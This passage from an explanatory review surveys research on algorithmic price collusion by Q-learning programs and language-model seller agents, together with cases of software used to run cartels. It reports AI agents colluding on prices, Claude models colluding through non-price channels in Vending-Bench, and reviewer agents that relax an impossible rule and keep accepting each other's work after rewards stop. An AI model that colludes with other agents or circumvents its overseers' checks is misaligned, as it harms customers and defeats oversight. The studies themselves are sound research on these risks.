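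Unlike those two experiments, Werner compared programs with people, by putting trained programs and human sellers in the same small market. With two sellers, markets run entirely by programs were always more collusive than markets that included a human. With three sellers, a single program among humans made the market more competitive. Prices rose above those in all-human markets only when most sellers used a program and the humans were inexperienced.

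### Two routes in a trading market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that both explanations apply in one model. Their Q-learning programs trade an asset whose true value they know. Other investors, called noise traders, buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price. When the programs trade heavily, the price moves towards the true value and uses up their advantage, so together they would earn more if each traded less, just as sellers in a product market would earn more together if each kept its price high.

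The programs see the market price but not each other's orders. When random trading is light and the price doesn't already track the true value closely, they learn a price trigger. A large price move suggests that somebody has traded too much, and they respond by trading aggressively for a while, which costs all of them money. Dou and colleagues proved that even perfectly rational traders could not sustain this scheme if random trading were heavy or the price closely tracked the true value. Traders need an informative price to detect cheating, but their own trades must also have little effect on the price, because otherwise colluding earns them no extra profit.

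The programs also made extra profits under those conditions, but through a different mechanism. Suppose a program tries an aggressive trade and random orders happen to push the price against it. The program records a large loss, ranks the trade low and rarely tries it again, so the low estimate stays in its table. If random orders push the price in its favour, the program repeats the trade, and averaging in later results corrects the high estimate. Only the underestimates of aggressive trades last, so all the programs end up trading too timidly.

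Dou and colleagues call the price trigger "artificial intelligence" and the learning bias "artificial stupidity". Investors on the other side of the market lose money to both. But the bias supports high profits only while all the programs are equally unsophisticated.

### The case that high prices are mistakes

Sceptics think learning errors also explain most of what the pricing experiments found. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied programs that buy and sell a storable good, as battery operators do. The programs quickly reached what looked like collusion, which Abada and Lambin traced to imperfect exploration rather than sophistication. Bichler and colleagues report that Q-learning programs do not collude at all if they explore enough. In Calvano's main example, each cell received about 20 random visits, which may not have been enough because the rival's behaviour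 kept changing.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, worked out how such errors can keep prices high when programs have no memory and so cannot punish. They call the mechanism spontaneous coupling. The two-price market shows how it runs if each program keeps just one profit estimate per price:

- While both charge the high price, each earns 0.337. An occasional trial of the low price earns 0.368, so one program's estimate for the low price creeps up until it overtakes the other estimate and the program switches.
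- The rival now earns 0.118 at the high price and soon switches too. Both earn 0.223, and both estimates for the low price sink towards that figure.
- Neither program now charges the high price often enough to correct its estimate, which still mostly reflects the time when both charged it. It looks better than 0.223, so both go back up at nearly the same time.

The programs cycle between prices and spend most of their time at the high one. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that the cycle disappears if a program updates its estimates for all prices at the same speed, because then no estimate becomes outdated. The cycle also depends on how often the programs experiment. In simulations, *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) found coupling at moderate rates of experimentation and none at high ones.

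A pricing program can keep all its estimates up to date by learning from prices the firm did not charge. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested this in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (2024). Once the program has seen the rival's price, it can use a model of demand to calculate what each of its other prices would have earned, and correct all of those estimates at once. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), programs with this full feedback charged competitive prices, while programs that learned only from the price they had charged ended up charging high prices.

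This comparison clearly shows that a learning error can raise prices, but it covers less than sceptics sometimes suggest. Its programs had no memory of past prices, so they could not punish a rival for cutting its price, and any high price had to be an error. The comparison does not show that patient programs with memory would also price competitively if they learned from every price.

In *Artificial Collusion*, first circulated in 2022, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel criticise the set-up itself. They accept that Q-learning can find genuinely collusive strategies, but say it takes too long to matter to a firm. The competitors must also run the same algorithm with the same settings and price list, and start it at the same moment. They argue that so much synchronisation would itself seem to need a cartel agreement. A firm would also have a reason to stop using Q-learning, because the first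 alternative pricing rule the researchers tried earned more.

### What the defenders answer

Calvano's controls are the best evidence against the claim that error explains all the high prices. If poor exploration alone produced them, removing memory or patience should not have lowered them, but in that experiment it did. Coupling and the results of Asker and colleagues show that memoryless programs can reach high prices under other designs. The mechanism therefore seems to vary with the design, so a high price from one program is weak evidence about why another program's price is high.

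It is less clear whether any firm would choose such a program. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, concedes that firms might do better with other software and studies what happens once they have committed to learning algorithms. Frick adds that, by den Boer and colleagues' own analysis, choosing learning algorithms can be stable if firms are patient or the algorithms learn fast enough.

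Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing. Werner cites researchers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba who described a pricing system based on a form of Q-learning, and reports that vendors of 27 percent of the third-party pricing tools for sellers on platforms such as Amazon claim their tools are self-learning. Such claims are weak evidence. Werner also lists large retailers that combine machine learning with other methods.

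Simpler pricing software can also lead to high prices. Many firms estimate a demand curve from their own past prices and sales, ignoring rivals, and then charge whatever price looks best on that curve. If rivals' prices tend to rise and fall with the firm's own, the firm underestimates how many customers it would lose by raising its price alone, so its estimated best price is too high. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) proves that when firms begin by experimenting within a range of similar prices, this routine leads all of them to prices above the competitive level, without any punishment of rivals.

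### A proof that high prices can lock in

Until recently nearly all the evidence on Q-learners with memory came from simulations. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, proved when such programs will keep charging a high price. In their model any number of firms experiment until a deadline and from then on always charge the best-looking price. Call the high price $p^C$ and the profit each firm earns when all charge it $\pi^C$. The firms charge $p^C$ for ever if two things hold for every firm's table at the deadline. The table must rank $p^C$ first, both in the state the market is in and in the state where everyone has just charged $p^C$. And in that second state, every other price $p$ must satisfy

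$$Q(p^C, p) \;\le\; \frac{\pi^C}{1-\delta}$$

so that no estimate for a different price exceeds the value of staying at $p^C$ for ever, which is 6.75 for the monopoly price in the two-firm test market. After that the programs only ever correct the cell for $p^C$. If the estimates for cutting are wrong, they stay wrong.

Chica and colleagues then proved that programs can reach this condition by chance, even when all their estimates start at zero. Their proof uses one path, on which every firm happens to draw the high price in every experimental period. The high price gets a positive estimate, and the others stay at zero because no firm has tried them. The chance of this path is positive but tiny. With two firms and fifteen prices, the guaranteed minimum chance of lock-in is below one in 50,000. Other paths also lead to lock-in, so this figure doesn't estimate how often it happens.

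The same proof works for the competitive price. The mechanism does not favour collusion as such, and the price the firms end up with depends on what they happened to try.

In a 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues proposed calling collusion genuine when reward and punishment sustain it, and spurious when the programs have failed to find the profitable price cut. Chica and colleagues classify lock-in from an empty table as spurious. They also give conditions under which the learned table contains a real punishment rule, including the grim trigger. Programs that explore for a long time try price cuts many times, so a low estimate of a cut's value is more likely to reflect how rivals responded. The theorem therefore doesn't show that collusion between Calvano's programs, which explored for hundreds of thousands of periods, was spurious.

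### Could a real market wait that long?

At the midpoint of Calvano's settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods to settle. That is 97 years if a period lasts an hour, or 16 years if it lasts ten minutes. A firm can't shorten the period at will, because customers need time to respond to a new price before the program can learn from its profit. Short periods also make the discount factor unrealistic. Frick calculates that a factor of 0.99 per half hour implies a yearly factor of about $10^{-77}$, which would make next year's profit worthless.

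Frick used soft actor-critic to test whether better algorithms learn faster. This method replaces the table with neural networks, so each observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices, and it experiments more where its estimates are uncertain. It maximises average profit and needs no discount factor. In 100 runs of the standard two-firm market, some pairs settled on high prices backed by punishment within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly pricing. After a forced price cut, these pairs punished for one period, then matched each other's small increases until they returned to the old price.

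In 36 percent of Frick's tests, a one-period price cut did not raise profit. In the rest, the gain was typically on the order of hundredths of a percent, which hardly any firm would notice. The 36 percent figure needs careful interpretation because the share was higher, at 41 percent, after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive and firms had little to gain from cutting anyway. The average collusion index at the end was about 0.30, and only about one run in ten passed 0.50. Firms picking prices at random from the permitted range would score 0.40. With three firms, the index was about 0.25. Frick showed that algorithms can learn real punishment faster, but not reliably.

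Firms could train their programs in a simulator before using them. To test how much of that training carries over, Calvano and colleagues took programs that had learned to collude with one partner and paired them with programs they had not trained with. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, because each program had learned to coordinate with its original partner. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but that is still tens of thousands of periods in a live market.

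The market would also have to stay stable. In Calvano's test with a rival that entered and left the market, the rival stayed for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 periods, which is six weeks or fourteen months if each period lasts an hour. Few markets go for decades without a new competitor or a change in costs. Financial markets are the most likely to be fast enough, since programs there can interact millions of times within days, but Dou and colleagues' results suggest that heavy random trading would prevent collusion through punishment.

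Frick also tried another modern method, proximal policy optimisation, which reached high prices much sooner. It pushed the index above 0.80 in around 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly pricing. But those programs had learned to charge a high price whatever the rival did, so a competitor could have undercut them and taken their customers without retaliation.

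## How do language-model agents behave as sellers, with and without a way to message each other?

Language-model agents can start pricing at once, without the years of live training that learning algorithms may need. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put pairs of these agents in the standard test market. By the end of 300 periods, which is less than two weeks if prices are set hourly, the agents were charging well above the competitive price, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not message each other. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have since adopted generative AI for pricing.

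### One goal, two wordings

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Each period an agent received its cost per unit, a price above which nobody would buy, and a table of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits over the last 100 periods. It also received a file of plans and a file of insights that it had written the period before. A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so these files were its only record of its own reasoning. The agents were not given the demand formula or told that their rival was a program. In a separate test, a single agent pricing as a monopolist found the best price in all 12 runs with the files and in 6 of 12 without them.

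Two versions of the prompt made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky experiments and included the line "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". An owner could pick either without a thought. Over 21 runs of each, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The first brought profits close to the monopoly level and sometimes pushed prices above the monopoly price, while the second led to an average price of 1.69 and a collusion index of about 0.55.

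The reminder about lower prices seems to have changed which considerations the agents focused on. It gave them no new information, since fresh agents under either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20 when asked beforehand whether undercutting increases sales.

A third prompt repeated the second and added that earlier profit is always preferable. The average price barely changed, to 1.685, and the agents expressed concern about price wars 1.8 times as often in their plans. A firm can prefer early profit and still have a discount factor far above the 0.39 that full collusion requires, so the small change in price is not very surprising.

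In February 2026 the researchers reran the first prompt on GPT-5.2, a model that is now a generation old. It still overcharged, with an average price of 1.79, but its profits give an index of only 0.43. Two firms that both held 1.79 throughout would score about 0.89, so some runs must have had unequal, unsteady or excessive prices.

Prompt wording also affected profits in auctions where two GPT-4 agents bid for an item worth the same to both and the higher bidder paid its own bid. When the prompt stressed that low bids save money, each agent's profit averaged 11.5 percent of the item's value. When it stressed that high bids win, the average was 0.6 percent. An owner also can't rule out collusion by asking the model. In October 2024, GPT-4 told Fish and colleagues that it would not help a user collude with other sellers.

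### Worry about price wars

The agents' written plans suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war, 221 of which were about avoiding one. This is weak evidence on its own, because the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its price.

To test whether the plans affected prices, the researchers rewound each of the 42 runs to an early period, between the 2nd and the 13th. They replaced one agent's plans with a sentence such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war", emptied its insights file, and let it choose its price again. Over 3,024 reruns, the price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original. When the inserted sentences recommended undercutting instead, the price was 0.038 lower. Emptying the insights file could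 have shifted prices by itself, but both experiments included that step and prices moved in opposite directions, so the content of the sentences must matter.

The effect is small compared with a monopoly markup of 0.925, and it was larger under the second prompt (0.058) than under the first (0.020). Fish and colleagues infer that agents with the first prompt already tended to avoid price wars. But those agents also already charged more, so they had less room to raise prices. An experiment on the first 13 periods is also better evidence of how prices start high than of what keeps them high 200 periods later.

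In the later periods, when a rival cut its price by ten cents, an agent with the first prompt typically lowered its own price by about one cent in the next period. An agent with the second prompt lowered its price by a fifth of a cent. These responses are weak punishments, if they are punishments at all. Only forcing an agent to cut its price can show how the others would respond to cheating.

Nobody has traced this caution to anything in the models' training. Fish and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from published antitrust cases and research papers. If so, every new case about pricing agents adds to the material later models learn from.

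### Four models, four kinds of market

GPT-4's behaviour need not be typical. Lee put four sellers in the market, gave them a trimmed version of the first prompt, and compared the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Each single-model market ran 20 times for 200 periods:

| Model | Average opening price | Share of monopoly rent | Average final price | Runs that settled |
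|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.50 | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.00 | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 2.74 | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.87 | none | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |

The share of monopoly rent is the collusion index in percent. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. In 14 of GPT-5 nano's 20 markets, prices drifted to around 3, where most customers stop buying. This brought its index down to −0.15, so the last row does not describe competition. GPT-5 nano's notes contained no profit calculation, only a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices, so the price followed whichever seller had moved last. On average, customers did slightly worse than under a full cartel, and the firms gained nothing.

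Something similar happened in four of the Gemini markets, where prices stayed at the opening 3.00. Each firm there earned less than half its competitive profit, while the agents described a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price and half between 1.6 and 2.2, and the agents called both outcomes tacit collusion. Agents that write about collusion may not be colluding, so searching their notes for the word would be an unreliable way for an investigator to detect it.

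Every Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50, in 220 cases each, regardless of who their rivals were. A rival could therefore learn from the opening price which model a seller was using, but not what the seller intended. BP in Perth, by contrast, chose its price rises for their effect on rivals.

Prices then fell for about 30 periods as sellers undercut one another and responded to each other's cuts. After that, Claude and Gemini almost stopped reacting. Claude changed its price in 3 percent of periods and Gemini in 8 percent, and they lowered their prices after only about one in five new undercuts. As a result, market prices tended to stay where they were when the two models stopped reacting.

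### The price leader's share

That pattern explains most of what happened when Lee mixed the models. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached an index of 0.92, higher than either model reached alone. Two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers reached 0.73, compared with an average of 0.48 when each model sold only against copies of itself. In both cases Gemini opened high, so prices stopped falling while they were still high. Claude and DeepSeek together reached only 0.33, compared with an average of 0.52 separately, because Claude opened lower and DeepSeek kept cutting as prices fell. With one seller of each model, the index was 0.02. None of these effects passes Lee's main statistical test after correction for seven comparisons, so the evidence comes from the overall pattern.

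GPT-5 nano also kept markets it shared with other models from converging. Only 11 of the 100 runs that included it converged, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without it.

Gemini earned the least of the three models that colluded. When selling alongside DeepSeek, it charged 1.85 on average while DeepSeek charged 1.79. Because of that difference, DeepSeek earned 87 percent of the monopoly rent per firm and Gemini 59 percent. If both Gemini sellers had lowered their price to 1.79, each would have earned about 0.178 per period instead of 0.167, but they rarely responded when a rival undercut them. DeepSeek also earned more than Claude, and Claude earned more than Gemini. In the market with all four models, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, and Gemini was again third.

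In the two-firm example, the lone price leader lost money only until its rival followed. Here the rivals followed but stayed a few cents below, so the leader earned less than they did for as long as the high price lasted. Even so, Gemini's 59 percent as leader was higher than the 24 percent that DeepSeek sellers earned among themselves. Fish and colleagues found a similar pattern when one GPT-4 agent used the first prompt and its rival used the second. Both overcharged, and the one that charged less earned more. Lee points out that an authority looking for the firm that led the price up will find the one that gained least.

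### What the agent sees and what it returns

The models in these experiments all read a raw list of past prices, including the rival's, and returned a single price every period. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, changed that arrangement and got different market outcomes. They tested several models in a setting with harsher competition, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller takes every customer. The competitive price there is practically the cost of production, and most of the standard learning algorithms they tried ended up near it.

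Language-model agents that set one price per period from the raw history kept prices high even in this market. Because each query to a language model costs money, the researchers also tested agents that were queried only every 25 periods. At each update, the agent read a summary of past results and its own notes, then gave a probability for each price on a list. A simple program drew prices using those probabilities until the next update. With two agents of this kind, prices drifted towards the competitive price.

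An agent that sees only the summary looks for prices that have recently been profitable. Bichler and colleagues could imitate such agents with a short program that keeps most of its old probabilities, shifts some weight to prices that have just earned money, and tries only a few higher ones. In a market where the cheapest seller makes every sale, a high price that the rival undercuts earns nothing, so the program shifts weight to lower prices. An agent that sees the full history of both prices can instead notice that the rival has kept its price high for ten periods and do the same.

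Pairing the two kinds of agent produced the strangest pattern, which the researchers call "anchor-and-harvest". Each period, one agent saw the raw history and named a price, while the other returned probabilities and could not see its rival's prices. The first held its price near the ceiling, and the second learned from its own profits how far it had to undercut that price to make the sale. Occasionally the first briefly dropped its price, took the customers, and then raised it again.

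An invented example shows why both firms can accept this arrangement. The cost is 1, the price ceiling is 2, and the second agent charges 1.90, making 0.90 on each customer while the first sells nothing. If the first agent charges 1.85 in every third period, it averages 0.28 per customer over time, and the second still averages 0.60. Near the competitive price, both would earn almost nothing.

The brief price cut resembles cheating and the return to the ceiling resembles the resets on Amazon, but the cycle can continue without either agent understanding the other. The agents also led simpler programs to raise their prices. Bichler and colleagues found that language-model agents facing a rule that just undercuts the cheapest rival quickly set a high price for the rule to follow. They conclude that an auditor who reads only the prompt and the model's name can miss what determines the price.

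### Patience, data and the number of sellers

Firms also differ in their goals and in what they can see. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied these one at a time, running each condition ten times for up to 1,000 periods. The agents used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a small open model that anyone can run on their own hardware. Two agents with a stated discount factor of 0.95 settled at a price of 1.80, 22 percent above the competitive price. Two agents with a discount factor of 0, which makes only the current period's profit count, settled at the competitive price of 1.47, as theory predicts.

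When a patient agent was paired with an impatient one, the price fell in between, at 1.62. In the run the researchers describe in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60. A seller that cared only about its current profit would have charged about 1.55 in response to 1.65, so even the impatient agent showed some restraint in undercutting its rival.

Hiding the rival's prices from one of two patient agents lowered the average to 1.58. Keppo and colleagues explain this with a version of the patience condition in which a rival notices a price cut only with probability $\rho$:

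$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^D-\pi^M}{(\pi^D-\pi^M)+\rho\,(\pi^M-\pi^N)}$$

With $\rho = 1$ this gives the same threshold of 0.39 in the test market, and a smaller $\rho$ raises it. But at a discount factor of 0.95, a 4 percent chance of detection is enough to hold the monopoly price. The agent without price data still saw its own sales, and with steady demand those fall as soon as a rival cuts its price. Poor monitoring therefore can't be the whole explanation.

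The agents' behaviour suggests a simpler explanation. The agent without data picked 1.60 and stayed there, and did not follow when its rival tried to go higher early on. The better-informed agent responded by using its extra data to undercut, moving to 1.55, close to the 1.53 that earns the most against a seller who never reacts.

More sellers also weakened collusion, though less than the published percentages suggest. Keppo and colleagues measure every price against 1.47, the competitive price for two firms, although that price falls as sellers join. Solving the same demand formula for each number of sellers gives these corrected figures:

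| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price charged | Reported rise | Corrected rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers reached the monopoly price, perhaps partly because it is a round number. Four sellers took 542 periods to bring their prices together, compared with 195 for two, but at a price of 1.63 they still earn more than half of the monopoly rent. Five sellers did not settle on a price within 1,000 periods. The 1.51 figure for five sellers is the lowest price any of them charged in the final period, averaged over the runs, so it understates what most customers of the other sellers paid.

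The researchers repeated the tests of patience and data on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with five runs each. They report the same pattern as before, with differences between the agents lowering the price. But for this model, the differences that were supposed to break collusion moved prices closer to what a well-run cartel would charge. Two patient agents charged 2.31, so far above the monopoly price that two firms at that level score only 0.14 on the profit-based collusion index. A patient and an impatient agent averaged 2.00, which scores 0.96, and agents with unequal data averaged 2.09, which scores 0.83.

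### Why the studies of mixed markets disagree

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers make collusion fragile, while Lee concludes that mixing models does not by itself reduce collusion. They disagree mostly because they varied different things. Lee gave every seller the same goal and data and varied only the model. Keppo's team mostly kept the model the same and varied the goal or the data, which changes what a seller gains from a high price or whether it can follow one.

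The two studies roughly agree where they overlap. When Keppo's team paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one, the price was 1.78, almost the same as for two large models, but it took more than twice as long to settle. When they paired a language-model agent with a Q-learning program, the two never settled in 1,000 periods. Prices ended 2 percent above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8 percent above if it had not. The Q-learning program was as disruptive as GPT-5 nano was in Lee's markets. In both studies, one seller that kept changing its price was enough to stop the others from settling.

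In both Lee's markets and the run that Keppo's team describe, the seller with the slightly lower price earned more. Keppo's team call the larger model the leader because its written reasoning focused on avoiding price wars and its price moved less. But it ended at the lower price, 1.75, while the smaller model ended at about 1.80.

### A plain instruction not to collude

Keppo and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without saying how. Prices dropped from 2.31 to 1.04 for two patient agents, and to nearly the same level for two impatient agents or one of each. When the agents had unequal data, prices averaged 1.44, just under the competitive price.

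This is the largest effect of any wording in these experiments, but no firm would want it, because at a price of 1.04 a seller earns about 0.02 per period, a tenth of its profit under ordinary competition. The agents seem to have taken the instruction to mean that they should charge almost nothing above cost, but the law requires only that firms decide independently. The researchers add that firms may have no reason to include the instruction and that outsiders could hardly verify it.

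The result also doesn't carry over reliably to other settings. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) tested three models, including GPT-5 Mini, in pairs of firms that chose quantities instead of prices, and found a ban in the prompt ineffective. The type of market may explain the difference, because a firm setting prices can look innocent by charging close to cost, while a firm choosing how much to sell has no equally obvious way to do so. This explanation is a guess, since one of the two studies had just five runs per condition.

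### Sellers that can write to each other

A single message could coordinate prices, which took the petrol retailers years of price changes. In Agrawal and colleagues' double auction (2025), buyers and sellers both post prices, and the sellers share a chat. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reran the auction as a small pilot with five buyers and five sellers on GPT-6-Luna, and a simulated chief executive pressed the sellers for higher margins. In each of five sessions, all five sellers asked the same price as each other every hour. But after 20 hours, only one session was trading clearly above the competitive price of \$90, at \$97.13. The other four were trading between \$86.68 and \$90.50.

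The sellers charged a common price but mostly did not form a cartel. The common price did not depend on past conversation. When Cahyono erased the sellers' memory and chat, they matched the last price in the public record of trades. Each seller had one lot an hour to sell and could gain nothing by undercutting, so the sellers had no reason to move the price in either direction.

The same model, GPT-6-Luna, charged far more without chat. Cahyono also ran five two-firm markets with no chat channel, using the first prompt from Fish and colleagues. After 30 periods, prices in three of them were between halfway to the monopoly price and 20 percent above it, and prices in the other two were even higher. The setups with and without chat differ in too many ways for this to show that talking lowers prices, but the results do show that a chat channel is neither necessary nor sufficient for high prices.

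Other results suggest that messages can help sellers collude. Cahyono reports that Agrawal and colleagues reduced coordination by monitoring the sellers and restricting their messages, which implies that the messages had contributed to it. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business. The models could communicate by means other than prices, and they used those means to collude. Fish and colleagues therefore think collusion might be worse in real markets than in their own experiment, where sellers could not message each other. That is plausible, but GPT-5.2, from about the same time, overcharged without any messages, so we can't tell from the Vending-Bench experiment how much communication added. Researchers have also studied concealed messages between agents, which someone reading the channel might miss.

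### Habits that outlast the reward

Cahyono's main experiment involves checking code rather than setting prices, but it tests whether agents stop colluding once the reason for it has gone, which the pricing studies leave open. Two agents each examine a piece of code and then judge the other's work. A rule lets them accept the work only based on the complete log, but the log is at least 2,000 characters long and messages are limited to 200, so the rule always requires them to reject. However, agents are rewarded when their verdict matches whether the work was actually right, which usually favours accepting. Cahyono counts it as collusion when both agents accept.

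Pairs of agents that never received a reward never colluded. Cahyono took 45 pairs that had started colluding, 15 each on GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and told them the rewards had stopped. The GPT pairs still accepted each other's work in 56 percent of episodes, the DeepSeek pairs in 100 percent and the Gemini pairs in 97 percent. Erasing both agents' memory ended the collusion in every pair.

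Although the agents could message each other throughout, only nine of the 45 pairs began with an explicit agreement. In the other 36, one agent relaxed the rule on its own and the other later did the same, so an investigator would have found no message proposing the scheme.

Replacing one of the two agents only partly stopped the collusion. With the rewards off, the newcomer always rejected, while the remaining agent still accepted in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model. With the rewards on, collusion returned within five episodes in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs when both agents were new. Calvano's Q-learning programs mostly stopped colluding when they were paired with an unfamiliar partner, but a language model that has come to treat a summary as good enough can apply that standard to any partner.

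Whether this counts as collusion is debatable, because the rule was impossible to satisfy and Cahyono calls accepting a summary a reasonable adaptation to it. The agents also did not become generally dishonest. In a follow-up with GPT-6-Luna, when an auditor asked whether the full log had arrived, none of the colluding agents lied to protect its partner. When Cahyono lifted the length limit and planted faulty work, the colluding agents read the logs and rejected nearly all the faulty work.

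For pricing, the finding about memory matters most. Fish and colleagues implanted plans in agents' notes and showed that a single sentence there can change an agent's next price. Here, the notes and chat kept a practice going after its reward had ended. To break such a habit, a firm would have to clear the agent's memory as well as change its instructions. Even that may fail in a pricing market. When Cahyono replaced one seller in the silent GPT-6-Luna markets with a fresh copy, the copy set its first price near its estimate of the most anyone would pay, and prices rose.

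## How can software carry out the scheme once the terms are set?

To run a cartel, two firms that have settled on a high price must still divide the sales, change the price when costs or demand move, check each other's prices and respond to any price cut. Managers used to do this work by talking, and every conversation risked leaving evidence. In the clearest cases involving software, managers still agreed on the terms themselves but left this work to a program.

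### The poster sellers on Amazon

In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, with fixing prices together with other sellers between September 2013 and January 2014. According to the OECD, the sellers designed pricing algorithms, shared them with one another and programmed them to follow their agreement. It was the department's first criminal prosecution of a conspiracy aimed specifically at online retail.

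The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided a separate case in 2016. According to the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Oxera's *The risks of using algorithms in business* (2020) names the sellers as GB eye and Trod.

The software in these cases was simple. A seller can tell a repricing program not to undercut a particular rival without speaking to that rival, and if both sellers do so, their prices will look as if they had agreed. The OECD stresses that the American case rested on the agreement to use the algorithms jointly, not on the algorithms themselves. The CMA has a separate category, the "predictable agent", for programs that follow price leaders and punish price cuts when there is no agreement between sellers.

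### Dividing the sales

Members of a human cartel often give each other quotas or territories, and then have to meet to compare sales figures. An online marketplace can make that unnecessary. Many platforms show shoppers only the cheapest offer for a product, in what sellers call the Buy Box. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, built an experimental market that works this way and breaks ties with a coin toss. Two sellers who charge the same price there each make about half of the sales without having to report anything to each other.

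If a firm won't accept an even split because it expects more than half, firms that sell several products can divide the products instead. Each then charges the monopoly price in its own market, so they don't need to agree on a price, and any sale by the other firm is an obvious breach. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin et al., 2024), language-model agents ran competing firms that could supply more than one good, and they came to dominate particular goods without any instruction to collude. Specialisation is weaker evidence of collusion than a high price, though, because a firm that can make one good more cheaply will concentrate on it under competition too.

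### Adjusting the price and watching rivals

The OECD points out that when costs or demand change, members of a human cartel have to renegotiate the price through meetings, calls, emails or a go-between. Firms using parallel algorithms avoid this because their software either calculates prices from market conditions with a shared formula or copies the price that one firm has calculated.

Pricing programs that copy each other can fail if neither sets a price independently. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, describe two Amazon sellers of a book about flies. One program charged 0.9983 times the other seller's price, while the other charged 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by about 27 percent, and the book's price reached nearly \$24 million.

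Firms used to monitor rivals by driving past their shops or asking them for their figures. The OECD thought that collecting the data might be the hardest part of monitoring, because public prices are scattered over many sellers and have to be gathered in a usable form. Programs that read prices off websites solve this for online shops. For petrol, researchers had tested a system as early as 2008 that used phone cameras to read the price boards at stations. It found the board in 92 percent of 52 test images and read the prices correctly in 88 percent of those. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) cites the US Federal Trade Commission on Amazon's own estimate that, for thousands of its most popular products, it can detect a price change almost anywhere on the internet within hours. These methods work only for posted prices, so rivals can't detect a discount offered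 privately to a large customer until sales start to shift.

### Three rules for answering a price change

When members of a human cartel notice a price cut, they have to decide whether it was cheating and how to respond. A program needs a rule for this in advance. Some learning algorithms find a punishment rule by themselves, but a programmer can also write one in a line or two.

The table shows how three such rules would work in the two-firm test market, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. Firm B runs the rule and sees firm A's price one period late. In the first two rows, A cheats by cutting its price. In the last row, A is the price leader, and unit cost rises from 1 to 1.20 after the first period and returns to 1 after the third.

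| B's rule | A charges | B charges |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: keep the high price until A cuts, then charge the competitive price for ever | 1.925, 1.66, 1.473, 1.473 | 1.925, 1.925, 1.473, 1.473 |
| Price matching: charge what A charged last period | 1.925, 1.66, 1.925, 1.925 | 1.925, 1.925, 1.66, 1.925 |
| Follow the leader: copy A up and down | 1.925, 1.98, 1.98, 1.925 | 1.925, 1.925, 1.98, 1.98 |

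Following the leader uses the same copying rule as price matching, but for a different purpose. B's program copies A's price changes whatever their cause, so it also follows a cut that A makes because costs have fallen. The trigger rule would treat that cut as cheating and start a price war.

The OECD expected price wars between such programs to be rare except after software errors. It quotes a 2015 account of a matching algorithm that malfunctioned and quickly set off a price war, in which some vendors lost thousands of dollars selling large televisions for pennies.

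### How matching removes the gain from a cut

If B's program instantly matches every price A sets, A can only choose the price they both charge. Cutting from 1.925 to 1.66 then lowers A's profit from 0.337 to 0.292 instead of raising it to 0.412, so A has no reason to cut even if it cares only about today's profit.

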